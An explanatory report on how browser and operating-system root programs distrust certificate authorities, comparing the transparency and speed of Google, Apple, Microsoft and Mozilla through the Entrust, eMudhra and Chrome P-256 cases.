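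Three of the four factors concern the CA's conduct rather than the damage, so a CA that handles a series of small mistakes badly could be more likely to be removed than one that handles a single serious failure well. Google does not say how it weighs the factors, so outsiders can't use the list to predict a decision.

Under the same version of the policy, Google does not, as standard practice, discuss ongoing public incident reports with a CA in private, advise on or approve the CA's planned response, or guarantee any particular outcome if the CA follows its plan. In its *Chrome Root Program Update* (2024), Google also reminded CAs that it has no authority to excuse them from the Baseline Requirements.

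Google refuses private discussions, arguing that relying on public information is the most transparent way to protect Chrome's users. This lets outsiders see the main evidence and makes private lobbying harder. But a CA has to choose its response without knowing whether Google will find it adequate.

Google can also take steps short of distrust. It can order an extra audit, for example to check that a CA has fixed a problem. It can also demand information, which the CA must normally provide within 14 days.

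Under Microsoft's *Security Incident Response Requirements*, a CA must email the company within 24 hours of discovering an incident. Unless Microsoft chooses another interval, the CA must then send an update every 24 hours until it has fixed the problem. Its final report must explain whether its latest audit detected the weakness and, if so, why the CA had not fixed it.

Microsoft can make the CA pay for an outside investigator or a new audit. It can also act outside the root store by marking files signed with compromised certificates as malware or blocking access to affected websites.

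Microsoft defines an incident broadly. The definition includes a stolen key and a physical break-in, but also a single wrongly issued certificate or a failure of the data centre's heating and cooling. It also covers any other issue that Microsoft thinks calls the CA's integrity or trustworthiness into question. A fairly minor mistake can therefore give Microsoft the formal right to remove a CA, even if Microsoft would be unlikely to use it.

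Apple says it acts when a CA has problems with "compliance and engagement" under its program and wider industry standards. It does not explain "engagement" on its page of changes. The word could cover a CA that responds poorly to questions or stays out of industry discussions, as well as one that breaks a technical rule.

### Routine pruning

A CA can also have a root removed without doing anything wrong. Google applies its test of value against risk to existing roots too, so it may remove a root that hardly anyone uses or that does not serve browser users broadly.

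Google's 15-year limit on root keys runs from the date in the auditor's report on the key's creation or the start date of the first known certificate containing the key, whichever is earlier. Google is phasing in the limit each April, beginning with the oldest roots, so some roots will last well beyond 15 years. The limit took effect in April 2025 for keys from before 2006 and in April 2026 for keys from 2006 and 2007. Keys from 2008 and 2009 follow in April 2027, and the transition ends in 2029.

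Closed programs are not alone in this. Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles* gives the same 15-year limit for websites and the same April dates.

The limit of two roots per CA takes effect on 15 September 2027. CAs with more than two had until 15 June 2026 to tell Google which they would keep and when they would phase out the others. A CA that already has two or more can add another only to replace one of them.

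Google designed the replacement process to avoid breaking websites. The CA must first use its old root to sign a certificate for the new one, so that certificates from the new root also work in copies of Chrome that have only the old list. Once Google has distributed the new root, the CA has 90 days to switch issuance to it. Google then applies a cut-off to the old root.

Two other rules can also lead to a cut-off:

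- From June 2026, Google began phasing out roots that break its rules against combining websites with other uses.
- From March 2027, it will do the same to roots that issue new certificates of any type for which the CA has not declared an automated system.

In both cases, the cut-off falls 90 days after the violation is detected. The first rule applied to the Spanish CA Firmaprofesional in 2026. In its incident report, the CA said it would accept a cut-off at the end of 30 September and would not seek an exemption or submit a replacement root for Chrome.

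Google's discretion can also help a CA, because Google can make exceptions to its limits on the age, purpose and number of roots. For an exception to the age or purpose limit, the CA must have applied for a replacement by a set deadline. For keeping a third root after September 2027, Google says only that it will decide case by case.

Microsoft says that, as a routine matter, it may remove a root used for signing software ten years after distributing its replacement, or earlier if the CA asks. In 2015 it said that it would remove such roots on that schedule, which gave CAs a firmer date. It may also disable roots whose cryptography has become too weak. It gives 2030 as the end of the secure life of roots with 2048-bit RSA keys, a common type.

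### How much notice a CA gets

Google can admit or remove a CA at its "sole discretion", and its policy states that a place on the list is "not guaranteed to any CA Owner". Google promises to consider the wider context of an incident before acting, but its policy sets no minimum notice that applies to all removals. The policy's 90-day periods apply only to particular rules. When they follow a violation, they run from the day it is detected, so a CA that learns of the problem late has less time.

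Google told CAs in 2024 that its goal was to allow at least 90 days between starting to consult them on a new rule and enforcing it.

After a security incident, Microsoft will normally give the CA seven days' written notice before acting, and the CA may propose an alternative. Microsoft will consider reasonable proposals but can reject any that it thinks would not serve its customers' best interest. The notice counts from when Microsoft sends it, even if nobody at the CA has read it.

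In an "Exceptional Circumstance", Microsoft can "immediately remove and/or disallow any certificate" that the CA has in the program, and it only has to make reasonable efforts to contact the CA first. The exception covers incidents in which Microsoft believes a compromise affects the security of a large number of its customers. Giving seven days' warning in such a case could do harm, because an attacker could keep using a stolen key in the meantime. But Microsoft alone decides whether the circumstances are exceptional.

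Microsoft has sometimes given much more than seven days' notice before a cut-off. It announced the WoSign and StartCom cut-off about seven weeks ahead, and it gave similar notice for Entrust, with an update in late February and a cut-off on 16 April (Microsoft, 2025). In the 2020 release, however, Microsoft set the cut-off dates to the first day of the release month. If the update came out later that month, some certificates would have lost trust after their owners had installed them.

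Apple's page of changes gives effective dates but no minimum notice period. On the page, Apple advises website operators and developers who use the affected certificates to move to another CA.

Notice to a CA may not reach the people who rely on its certificates. Microsoft requires CAs to agree that it may contact customers who would be badly affected by a removal, but the agreement does not oblige Microsoft to contact them. *Microsoft's Revocation of Verisign's G5 Root Certificate*, by the security company Airlock Digital, describes a change that the company had to investigate for itself. Windows was treating an old VeriSign certificate as revoked, although it was on none of the public revocation lists and the online status service still listed it as valid. Airlock found that Windows had marked the certificate "disabled". When Airlock wrote this, Microsoft's release notes did not mention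 the change.

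## How much of their reasoning do the programs publish?

Google has publicly explained several of its removals. On its page of changes, Apple gives a single sentence that covers every CA. Microsoft gave reasons when it acted against WoSign and StartCom in 2017, but when it acted against Entrust in 2025, it published only a list of certificates and a date.

All three companies publish their rules, and much of the evidence about CAs' mistakes is public too. But outsiders often can't see how a program got from the rules and the evidence to its decision.

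### Three explanations of one removal

Google, Apple and Microsoft all announced action against Entrust within about eight months, and the same nine roots appear on all three lists. Entrust is one of the oldest certificate authorities. *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) traces its persistent problems back to 2020, and Entrust acknowledged issuing certificates incorrectly.

Google was the first to act against Entrust, on 27 June 2024. In *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), the Chrome team began with its test of value against risk, then said that over six years Entrust had repeatedly failed to comply with the rules, broken its promises to improve, and made no measurable progress. It cited Entrust's public incident reports as evidence.

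Google also moved the cut-off from the end of October to 11 November to coincide with the release of Chrome 131. It added a note to the post giving the new date and the reason for it.

Google did not say in the post which incidents counted most or what improvement would have been enough. Another CA could learn from it that broken promises matter, but not how many Google will tolerate.

Still, Google published enough of its reasoning for Entrust to respond. Wilkinson (2024) replied for the company the following week in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*. He said Entrust was disappointed but understood what had led to the decision, and he gave the company's account of the incorrectly issued certificates.

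Outsiders could also respond, because the notice went to the CCADB's public mailing list as well. In the thread, *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* (2024), Kurt Seifried asked whether Gmail would stop accepting Entrust's logo certificates, which let an email program show a company's verified logo beside its messages. Hanno Böck added that he had recently found that many of these certificates violated the required image format.

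Apple's notice came later and covered more types of certificate. Apple set a cut-off of 15 November 2024 for Entrust's email, timestamping and logo certificates as well as those for websites. The notice is undated, but in December Word to the Wise's *Stop using Entrust for your BIMI Certificates* (2024) described the change as recent.

Apple gives only a general reason, problems with "compliance and engagement", and cites no incidents. It uses the same sentence for all five CAs on the page. Entrust, the Hungarian CA Netlock and the Spanish CA AC Camerfirma share an effective date, but a reader can't tell whether they had similar problems. Apple also doesn't say whether anything was wrong with Entrust's email certificates or whether it had lost confidence in the company as a whole.

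The timing confused people in the industry. Soroko and Callan (2025) pointed out in *Root Causes 458*, a podcast from the rival CA Sectigo, that the notice had arrived with a system update nearly a month after the cut-off. A customer could have bought an email certificate from Entrust on 16 November, checked that it worked on an iPhone, and seen it fail in December. Callan was not certain he had read the notice correctly and had asked contacts at Apple to confirm his reading.

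Entrust told its customers about the change while Apple was still testing it in beta releases, so some of them may have had warning before their certificates failed. Entrust also arranged for Sectigo, a competitor, to supply replacement email certificates. Sectigo, which gave one of the public explanations of Apple's decision, therefore stood to gain from it.

Microsoft (2025) published its release note on 25 February, with a cut-off of 16 April. The note lists 14 Entrust roots, including five from 2022 that are not on Google's or Apple's list. It contains no reasons or evidence. Microsoft had room to include them, since it used the same note to explain how a new list of Certificate Transparency logs would work in Windows. It also warned readers that it had changed the time stamp on its list of untrusted certificates without changing the contents.

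The decision itself surprised few people in the industry, because Soroko and Callan had already discussed a draft of it in January.

| | Google | Apple | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 27 June 2024 | About December 2024 | 25 February 2025 |
| Cut-off | 11 November 2024 | 15 November 2024 | 16 April 2025 |
| Scope | Nine roots, for websites | Ten roots, for websites, email, timestamps or logos | 14 roots, with no purposes listed |
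| Reasons stated | Six years of compliance failures, broken promises and lack of progress | Problems with "compliance and engagement" | None |
| Evidence cited | Public incident reports | None | None |

Mozilla, the open program, set its own cut-off for Entrust at 30 November 2024. The decision it posted to its mailing list also covered Entrust's plan to vet customers for another CA, SSL.com. Mozilla supported the plan on the understanding that SSL.com would check control of domains, issue the certificates and take responsibility for any incidents. Entrust and its customers therefore knew how Mozilla would treat them before and after the cut-off.

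### Rules, evidence and reasons

A program can publish its rules but not the evidence against a CA, or publish both but not its reasons for acting. People who call a program "transparent" or "closed" often don't distinguish among the three.

The programs are most open about their rules, and they have become more so. Google (2026) keeps a dated change history of its policy, along with archived versions. Apple has put its policy, application process and other program documents on GitHub, and Microsoft now posts requirements and announcements there too. GitHub lets a CA compare the old wording with the new, whereas a company can change the wording of an ordinary web page without leaving a trace.

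Much of the evidence is public because Chrome requires certificate authorities to report incidents publicly. Apple's and Microsoft's staff can read the same reports, so outsiders have a fair idea of what all three companies could have known about Entrust. But outsiders can't tell how Apple and Microsoft judged that evidence. Microsoft's cut-off fell five months after Google's. Microsoft may have given more weight to the disruption for customers, or it may just have been slower, and the reports on Bugzilla don't show which.

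Some evidence also remains private, including CAs' incident updates to Microsoft.

Google's handling of the Indian CA eMudhra in 2026 shows that a program can also publish its reasons. On 17 October a security researcher reported that eMudhra had generated the keys of eight intermediates with almost no randomness, so anyone could easily work out the private keys. Google blocked those keys and then removed one of eMudhra's two roots from its list.

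The other root had no known weak keys beneath it. Google and others asked eMudhra on Bugzilla how it generated and managed its keys. In *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, the Chrome Root Program said the answers had neither met its expectations nor shown that the risk was limited to the eight keys. It therefore set a cut-off for the second root too, although eMudhra had already announced that it was leaving the business.

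This explanation is more specific than the one Google gave for Entrust. It identifies the question eMudhra failed to answer, so another CA in the same position would know what to provide. Google also published a notice about Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock with advice for affected websites. But Google has no duty to publish any of this, and in December 2026 it made a much larger change with very little explanation.

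### Chrome's deadline for P-256 keys

On 3 December 2026, Google's Chrome team announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* that it intends to stop trusting ECDSA P-256 CA keys from 15 March 2027. ECDSA is a common method for making digital signatures, and P-256 is one of the mathematical curves it can use. Visitors to a website that depends on such a key will see a full-page warning.

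Google presented the change as part of the move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and said it was speeding up because of "increased urgency". This doesn't explain why Google singled out P-256, because the replacement keys that CAs will use for now, RSA or the larger curve P-384, are not post-quantum either. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, recalls that experts had expected a quantum computer to defeat P-256 and P-384 together. If they were right, switching from one to the other would gain little. Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, also notes that Google had not given its reason for singling out P-256.

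Google gave far more practical detail in a post to the CCADB list on 4 December. According to *Chrome sperrt ab März Zertifikate mit P-256-CA* (Cornelißen, 2026), the rule starts at midnight UTC with Chrome 164 and covers roots, intermediates and the certificates one CA uses to vouch for another. A website's own key may use P-256 for now.

Unlike the cut-off for Entrust, this one makes no allowance for certificates issued before the deadline. Few websites should need that allowance, because more than 99% of the affected certificates will expire before March. But a site's software could automatically renew its certificate under the same CA, and the new one would fail on 15 March. Google also warned that more changes could follow, possibly with less notice.

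Google counted about 330 intermediates and three roots that used P-256 keys on 2 December. They belonged to eight CA owners, and roughly a quarter of the valid website certificates that Chrome trusted depended on them. Google contacted the owners directly and did not publish their names.

Hurst worked out the names from public records. He downloaded the CA certificates recorded in the CCADB, checked each one's key type, and found 340 that used P-256, belonging to eight of the 43 CA owners in Chrome's program. He then used Certificate Transparency logs to estimate that 23% of unexpired certificates depended on them. His figures are close to Google's, so in this case outsiders could check the size of the problem without Google's help.

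Google's own CA, Google Trust Services, is the most affected. It accounted for 15.2 of Hurst's 23 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for Sectigo and 2.0 for SSL.com. Hurst, who founded Google Trust Services, says it chose P-256 because the signatures are smaller and faster to check, which made websites load more quickly.

It also had no larger ECDSA keys in reserve. All nine of its ECDSA intermediates used P-256, while SSL.com had four with P-256 keys and 48 with larger ones.

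CircleID's *Chrome Plans to End Trust in P-256 CA Keys in March 2027* reports that Google Trust Services responded by announcing a temporary halt to new ECDSA certificates while it sets up intermediates with larger keys. Google Trust Services still issues RSA certificates, and Cyber Security News Report's *Chrome will distrust P-256 CA keys on March 15, 2027* (2026) says it now recommends them. Let's Encrypt, the largest CA on the web, doesn't need to replace any CA keys because its ECDSA roots and intermediates already use P-384.

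Large websites will have to move too. Kade (2026), in *Chrome P-256 Certificate Warning*, checked 64 popular American sites on 4 December and found that eight depended on a P-256 CA, including Gmail, YouTube, ChatGPT and GitHub. All eight will have to renew their certificates before the deadline anyway.

Microsoft followed within a day. Cornelißen reports that the company will stop trusting P-256 roots in Windows on 23 February 2027 and in Edge on 15 March. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Edge and WebView2 to Distrust P-256 CA Certificate Chains* (2026) adds that the Edge change also covers apps that display web pages through Microsoft's WebView2 component. Mozilla set no deadline and said it would first talk to the affected CAs.

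### What is known about the cause

The day before Google's post, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement with two other federal bodies, it said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. It did not name an algorithm.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, and they confirmed that its 2 December announcement referred to these discoveries. They too named no algorithm, but they said the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the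 public.

The established connection is therefore between the AI companies' findings and the government's announcement. Google mentions neither in the text of its post. It links to an NSA document, but only where it recommends certificates that meet CNSA 1.0, an NSA standard.

Press reports have sometimes gone further. AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) gets the order of events right, but that order doesn't show that the warning caused the move. Martin attributed the phrase "increased urgency" to the NSA, while Google used it without attribution. Hurst thinks Chrome's rule supports the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda's reading of the NSA's advice as a warning about 256-bit elliptic curves such as P-256. But Hurst also says that nobody has revealed what the advance is. Neither AI company has said that its findings concern P-256,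 and Google has not said whether it knows what those findings are.

Mozilla was more forthcoming about what it knew, what it was guessing and how worried it was. *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026) quotes its cryptographers Dennis Jackson and John Schanck as writing that nobody had told Mozilla what the discoveries were. They said they were assuming a substantial advance in breaking at least one widely used system with ordinary computers. They thought this could pose an "immediate but narrow threat" to valuable targets from well-resourced states.

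### Would full reasons help attackers?

Google's published reasons for distrusting Entrust gave attackers nothing new, because they concerned the company's conduct and the evidence was already on Bugzilla. Apple and Microsoft could have cited the same reports. A root program can defend its silence by arguing that a full explanation would help attackers, but that argument is weak in Entrust's case.

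In the eMudhra case, anyone who knew which keys were weak could have used them to impersonate websites, so Google blocked the keys before it explained the problem. It published its first account on 20 October, three days after the researcher's report.

A weakness in a widely used algorithm is harder to handle, since no browser maker can block it overnight. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They say they consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. A root program that held such information would be reckless to publish all of it before websites had changed their keys.

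But a program can publish part of its reasoning. Google could have said whether its decision rested on information it could not share. It could also have explained why P-384 was acceptable for now when P-256 was not. Its deadline had already drawn attention to P-256, so another sentence or two might have done little additional harm, though official confirmation of a weakness could still help an attacker decide where to look. Mozilla's post shows that a browser maker can describe its assumptions and how serious they are without revealing a method.

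CAs can comply with the P-256 rule without knowing the reason for it. They need to issue from different keys, and Google has told them which kinds it accepts. Entrust, by contrast, had to know what Google thought was wrong before it could try to fix it.

A CA does need the reason to argue about the date. The work falls in December, when, as Hurst notes, most operations teams avoid changing their systems. A CA that wants until June would have to show that the delay is safe, and it can't do that without knowing what Google is worried about. Mozilla had read the same government warning and had not set a date. CAs can't tell whether Google knows more than Mozilla or is just more cautious.

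The rule applies to every CA in the store, which gives some protection against bias. Google's own CA has the most certificates to replace, so the rule is unlikely to be an attempt to favour the company's business. That protection is missing when a program removes a single CA, so the program's stated reasons matter more.

### The risk of lawsuits

Fear of lawsuits could also explain some of the silence, particularly about individual CAs. Publicly calling a CA incompetent can drive away its customers, and the CA may sue if the claim is wrong. Neither Apple nor Microsoft gives this reason in its Entrust notice, so whether it influenced them is guesswork.

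Google's announcement suggests one way to limit the risk. The Chrome team relied on reports that Entrust had filed itself, and described its conclusion as "our opinion". In reply, Wilkinson accepted much of the background. A less cooperative CA might have disputed every statement, so the next removal may not go as smoothly. Withholding the reasoning wouldn't remove the risk entirely, because a CA can also sue over the removal itself.

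### Delaying reasons instead of denying them

A program that can't safely explain a decision immediately could explain it later. Google's three-day gap in the eMudhra case shows that this can work when the program can block the danger quickly.

Details of a weakness in a common algorithm would take much longer to become safe to publish. The obvious date for a fuller account of the P-256 decision is 15 March 2027, but Chrome's rule doesn't cover websites' own P-256 keys, and Mozilla has no deadline. If the reason is a weakness in the curve, publishing the details in March could still expose many sites. Neither Google's post nor the AI companies' joint statement gives a date for saying more.

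Delayed publication also harms some CAs more than others. Entrust had about four and a half months between Google's announcement and the cut-off. If Google had withheld its reasons until after the cut-off, other CAs could still have learned from them and outsiders could still have judged the decision, but Entrust would have had no chance to correct a mistake before its customers left.

A program could avoid this by giving the CA its reasons in confidence immediately and publishing them later, on a date announced in advance. The confidential reasons would have to be specific enough for the CA to contest. Without an announced date, the CA couldn't tell whether the program was delaying publication or refusing it.

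## Do closed programs act faster than open ones?

The available evidence does not show that closed programs act faster than open ones. In October 2026 a researcher told the root programs that eight of eMudhra's intermediate keys were compromised. Mozilla, which runs the open program, blocked them in under three hours, and Google blocked them the same day. Apple took two days and Microsoft took three. Earlier removals don't show that closed programs are consistently faster either. None of the programs, open or closed, admits new certificate authorities quickly.

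Discretion, the power to act without anyone else's agreement, is different from secrecy, which means keeping the action or its reasons from the public. Mozilla's program has a lot of discretion and little secrecy.

### The first three days

The eMudhra case is close to a natural experiment, because all four programs trusted the CA, and a researcher who goes by Wayne reported the same problem to all of them on Saturday 17 October. To prove it, Wayne signed a short message with each of the eight keys.

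| Program | Received the report | Blocked the intermediates | Action on eMudhra's second root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | 17 October, 20:06 UTC | 17 October, complete at 22:59 UTC | Cut-off at the end of 16 November |
| Google | 17 October, 18:05 UTC | 17 October | Cut-off at the end of 16 November |
| Apple | 17 October | 19 October | Removed from the file used by Mac command-line tools on 9 November |
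| Microsoft | 17 October | 20 October | Removal from Edge scheduled for 16 November |

Mozilla's times come from Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, the notice Mozilla posted to its mailing list. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) gives the time of the report to Chrome's team, which was two hours before the report to Mozilla. The dates of all four blocks appear on *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website Jackson runs. Jackson works for Mozilla, but Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs* confirms Apple's date.

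The gap between the programs may be smaller than it appears in the table. If Apple received the report when Mozilla did and acted early on the 19th, Apple took only about 28 hours. Apple may also have had good reason to test for longer, because its block covers Mail and every app that uses its networking and security frameworks, so a mistake could have broken more than a browser.

The programs also did not act independently. Mozilla says it worked with the others after its own block. Apple and Microsoft might have acted sooner if Firefox and Chrome had not already protected their users, or later if nobody had helped them.

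This one case shows that an open program can act quickly in an emergency, but not that open programs are generally faster, particularly since Google, which decides privately, also acted on the first day.

### Three days of secrecy, then a public thread

Mozilla imposed the block without first debating it in public. It published its first notice on 20 October, three days after the report. In the meantime the programs investigated, and on the 19th they notified other organisations that maintain lists of trusted roots, such as the makers of operating systems and programming tools.

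Jackson opened a ticket on Mozilla's Bugzilla on about 18 October, and Wayne attached the proof the same day (*eMudhra*, 2026). The ticket is now public, but that doesn't establish whether it was public at first. Mozilla probably restricted access initially, because an open ticket with the proof attached would have revealed the problem two days before the announcement. Either way, the three-day wait shows that Mozilla combined brief secrecy with later openness.

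Mozilla still withheld some information on the 20th. Its notice identified the affected certificates and told other organisations how to protect their users, but did not explain how the keys had become compromised. Jackson promised more information "as soon as circumstances allow". Within minutes Arvid Vermote, a reader of the list, asked whether other CAs might have the same weakness. Google disclosed more in its statement the same day, which gave weak randomness as the cause.

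On the first day of publicity, a closed program explained more about the cause than Mozilla's open one did. Mozilla was more open over the following weeks, mostly because anyone can ask questions and read the answers on Bugzilla.

While the programs kept quiet about the weak keys, other CAs could not check their own keys for the same fault, and people who used software without a block did not know that they were exposed. But publishing on the 17th would have told attackers about the keys before Apple, Microsoft and dozens of smaller projects had acted. Three days of secrecy looks like a reasonable compromise, though nobody can say how many attackers it stopped. eMudhra has reported no known misuse.

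### The second root took a month

The programs dealt with the root above the weak keys fairly quickly. Mozilla removed it from its list on 20 October. The removal protected other software that copies Mozilla's list and can't block a single intermediate certificate, though Firefox itself didn't need it. Apple blocked the root on 23 October, and Google removed it in version 43 of Chrome's list.

Removing that root alone left six of the eight intermediates trusted through an old root belonging to Sectigo, a much larger CA. These six could issue website certificates, and each existed in two versions, one signed by eMudhra and the other by Sectigo. Apple therefore had to block 12 certificates. Google blocked the intermediates' keys, which covered both versions. A program that could only remove whole roots would have had to remove Sectigo's too, breaking websites unrelated to eMudhra.

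eMudhra's other root was a harder decision, because nobody had found a weak key beneath it. The public questions on Bugzilla about how the company handled its keys continued after 22 October, when eMudhra (2026) announced that its board had decided to leave the global website certificate business. That business brought in only about 1% of the company's revenue, according to IANS's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026), which may help explain why eMudhra gave it up within five days.

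The inquiry turned up a further problem, and on 7 November eMudhra revoked another eight intermediates (anoni.net community, 2026, *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline*). eMudhra said these keys were not weak, but it could not show that it had handled them according to its own published rules. It confirmed the problem after the root programs had discussed one of those rules, but did not say in its report which program had raised the matter. When eMudhra filed the report on Bugzilla on 10 November, a commenter asked why it had not given key compromise as the reason for the revocations. eMudhra had not answered by 14 November.

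Google and Mozilla then set the same cut-off, one second before midnight UTC on 16 November, 30 days after Wayne's report. Microsoft scheduled an update for the same day to end Edge's default trust in four eMudhra roots, including this one. The open program and two of the closed ones therefore chose the same date for the slower decision. They may well have coordinated, so this is weak evidence that each would have taken a month on its own.

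Microsoft's measure was also harsher than a cut-off, because Edge was due to stop trusting the root altogether. Microsoft had been the last to block the weak keys but was about to take the strictest action on the second root, so a program's speed in an emergency doesn't predict how severe it will be later.

### Who had to hurry

Firefox users reported that they could not open two Indian government sites, tec.gov.in and udyamregistration.gov.in, and Mozilla merged both complaints into the eMudhra ticket. The complaints' titles mention an insecure connection but not which measure caused it.

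American universities also had to replace certificates quickly. InCommon, which supplies certificates to universities and research institutions, announced on 10 November that its eMudhra issuer was "no longer viable for public trust". It switched to another CA, SSL.com, for new certificates and asked institutions to replace the affected ones by the end of 16 November.

This may have been the second move in a month for some of them. In late October eMudhra said that a group of American customers with about 30,800 certificates had switched to the root that had no known weak keys. The anoni.net community infers that the group was InCommon, though eMudhra's report describes it only as a university federation in North America. A faster decision on the second root could have spared these customers the first move, but it would have come before eMudhra had much chance to answer.

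### Why Apple's command-line tools waited

Apple protected Safari on 19 October, but some of the tools that programmers use on a Mac stayed exposed for another three weeks.

Safari and most Mac apps check certificates through Apple's frameworks, which download new blocks automatically. Tools such as curl, which fetches files from the web, and git, which manages source code, read a list of roots stored in a file on the Mac. Apple's block doesn't affect these tools, and they don't check whether a CA has revoked a certificate. Apple could make them reject the blocked certificates only by changing the file.

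Apple made the change for the three newest versions of macOS on 9 November, 23 days after the report. It used its malware removal tool to deliver the change to older versions, back to macOS 10.15, on 20 November, according to hoakley (2026), in *Compromised eMudhra certificates, an update*. Users of still older versions have to edit the file by hand.

This is the clearest comparison in the case because the company, its authority and its information were the same for both groups of programs. Apple protected one group in two days and the other in 23. It didn't need to make a new judgement about eMudhra in between, but it had no way to send the change to the second group without a software update.

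Other projects had the same difficulty. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* reports new releases of Ubuntu's root list, the Go programming language and several Python and Rust packages. Fixes for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, and for a package used by PHP developers were still pending. Users still had to install each fix after its release.

### What a decade of removals shows

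Ma, Austgen and colleagues (2021) provide the best older measurements in *Tracing Your Roots*. They collected 619 snapshots of root lists from ten providers, dating from 2000 to 2021. For the CAs that Mozilla had removed since 2010 for urgent security reasons, they counted how many days before or after Mozilla each other provider dropped the same roots. They left out Chrome because it was still moving to its own list.

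The table gives their counts for Apple and Microsoft. The last column lists what Mozilla had done before it removed the roots from its list.

| CA, and date of Mozilla's removal | Apple | Microsoft | Mozilla's earlier action |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, October 2011 | 6 days later | 37 days earlier | Emergency update on 29 August 2011 |
| CNNIC, July 2017 | 758 days earlier | 944 days later | Refused certificates issued from April 2015 |
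| StartCom, November 2017 | One root still trusted after 1,175 days | 53 days earlier | Partial distrust from late 2016 |
| WoSign, November 2017 | Never in Apple's list | 53 days earlier | Partial distrust from late 2016 |
| Certinomis, July 2019 | Up to 577 days later | Still trusted after 607 days | None described |

The closed programs' apparent leads over Mozilla are mostly products of the method. Microsoft appears to have acted before Mozilla in three of five cases, and Apple in one, by two years. In the DigiNotar case, attackers had obtained the CA's keys and forged certificates for prominent websites. In the snapshots, Microsoft dropped the root at the end of August and Mozilla in October, but Mozilla had already sent Firefox users an update on 29 August. Apple followed on 9 September.

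Apple and Mozilla restricted CNNIC, the Chinese internet registry, within a few months of each other, so Apple's two-year lead in removing the registry's roots overstates how much faster it acted. Apple removed the roots in mid-2015 but kept a list of 1,429 existing certificates that would still work. Mozilla left the roots in place and had its code reject newer certificates. Mozilla also began restricting WoSign and StartCom nearly a year before Microsoft did.

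After these corrections, Mozilla looks at least as fast as the other two in every case. Ma and colleagues call it the most responsive program, but their sample favours that conclusion because they started from Mozilla's removals. If Apple had quietly dropped a dangerous CA that Mozilla kept, the case would not be in the table. They also warn that their dates are approximate and suitable only for comparisons of months or years, so the study can't be used to determine which program responds faster when the difference is a matter of hours.

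The CNNIC case followed the same two-stage pattern as eMudhra, and it shows that a program can contain a danger quickly but be very slow to decide whether the CA should stay. Google discovered that an intermediate under CNNIC's root was issuing forged certificates, and Chrome, Mozilla and Microsoft all revoked the intermediate immediately. They differed on what to do about CNNIC itself, and Microsoft kept trusting its roots until 2020.

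Two other measurements in the study suggest that the differences depend more on the company than on whether its process is closed. Apple and Mozilla had removed roots with weak 1,024-bit keys by October 2015, while Microsoft took until September 2017. The average Mozilla list contained 1.2 expired roots, Apple's 2.9 and Microsoft's 9.9. Microsoft's list is larger, but not by enough to account for the gap.

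Projects that copied Mozilla's list were often slow too, even though they had no need to deliberate because Mozilla had already made and published the decision. After Mozilla removed Certinomis, a French CA, Node.js took 109 days to follow, Android took 430 and Amazon's version of Linux took 630.

In an older case, a 2014 breach at India's National Informatics Centre, a government agency, led to false certificates for Google and Yahoo websites. Google had pushed blocks to Chrome users by 3 July, according to its *maintaining digital certificate security* (2014), and made the breach public the following Tuesday. SecurityWeek reported Microsoft's block after that, without giving its exact date. Microsoft probably acted several days later than Google, but openness can't explain the gap, because neither company held a public debate first.

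### The TrustCor dates

Microsoft's closed program might seem to have acted faster than Mozilla's open one against the certificate authority TrustCor. Mozilla opened a public discussion of TrustCor on 8 November 2022 and announced its decision on 30 November, with a cut-off the same day. Microsoft's cut-off appears to have been 1 November, a week before the discussion began.

But a cut-off date isn't necessarily the day a program acted. If Microsoft dated this one to the first of the release month, as it did with its 2020 cut-offs, it could have acted at any time in November. Microsoft may therefore have acted before Mozilla's discussion ended, but the dates don't prove it.

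If Microsoft did act first, it was by a few weeks at most. A delay that long could matter if a CA were actively issuing false certificates, but in such an emergency Mozilla would not have to wait for its discussion to end, as the eMudhra case shows.

### Admission is slow everywhere

Only Mozilla publishes a general estimate of how long admission takes. Its *CA/Application Process* gives "up to two years" for a new CA, or longer if the CA is slow to supply information.

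Public discussion accounts for little of this time. It normally lasts six weeks, after which Mozilla has five business days to make sure someone posts a summary and then allows one more week for final objections. These steps take about eight weeks, or roughly 8% of a two-year application, although Mozilla can extend the discussion if someone raises a serious concern. Mozilla also adds new roots in batches about every three months, which lengthens the wait after approval.

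Mozilla's queue in March 2026 is consistent with this. Only one of its 30 requests was under public discussion, so most applicants would still have been waiting even if Mozilla had abolished that step.

The closed programs are hard to compare with open ones on speed because none of them publishes how long an application typically takes. Google holds the same six-week discussion, so it saves no time there, and Apple sets no deadline for its review. Microsoft has suspended new applications, so it is the slowest of the four for a newcomer, however quickly it handles an application once it is under way.

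### Where the speed comes from

A program could be fast because it has the authority to act alone, a technical means of sending out a block, enough staff, or secrecy. The evidence from the cases is strongest for the technical means.

Apple's command-line tools show the effect of the technical means with almost everything else held constant. Delays in software that copies Mozilla's list suggest the same effect, although volunteers maintain some of those projects and may have less time. Many of these projects also can't apply a cut-off date. When Mozilla set one for Symantec's roots in 2020, Debian, a version of Linux, had to choose between full trust and none. It removed most of the roots within days, but this broke things and drew many complaints, so Debian put them back.

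But Apple, Microsoft, Mozilla and Google all had a way to send out blocks in October 2026, so that can't explain why Apple and Microsoft were two or three days slower than the other two.

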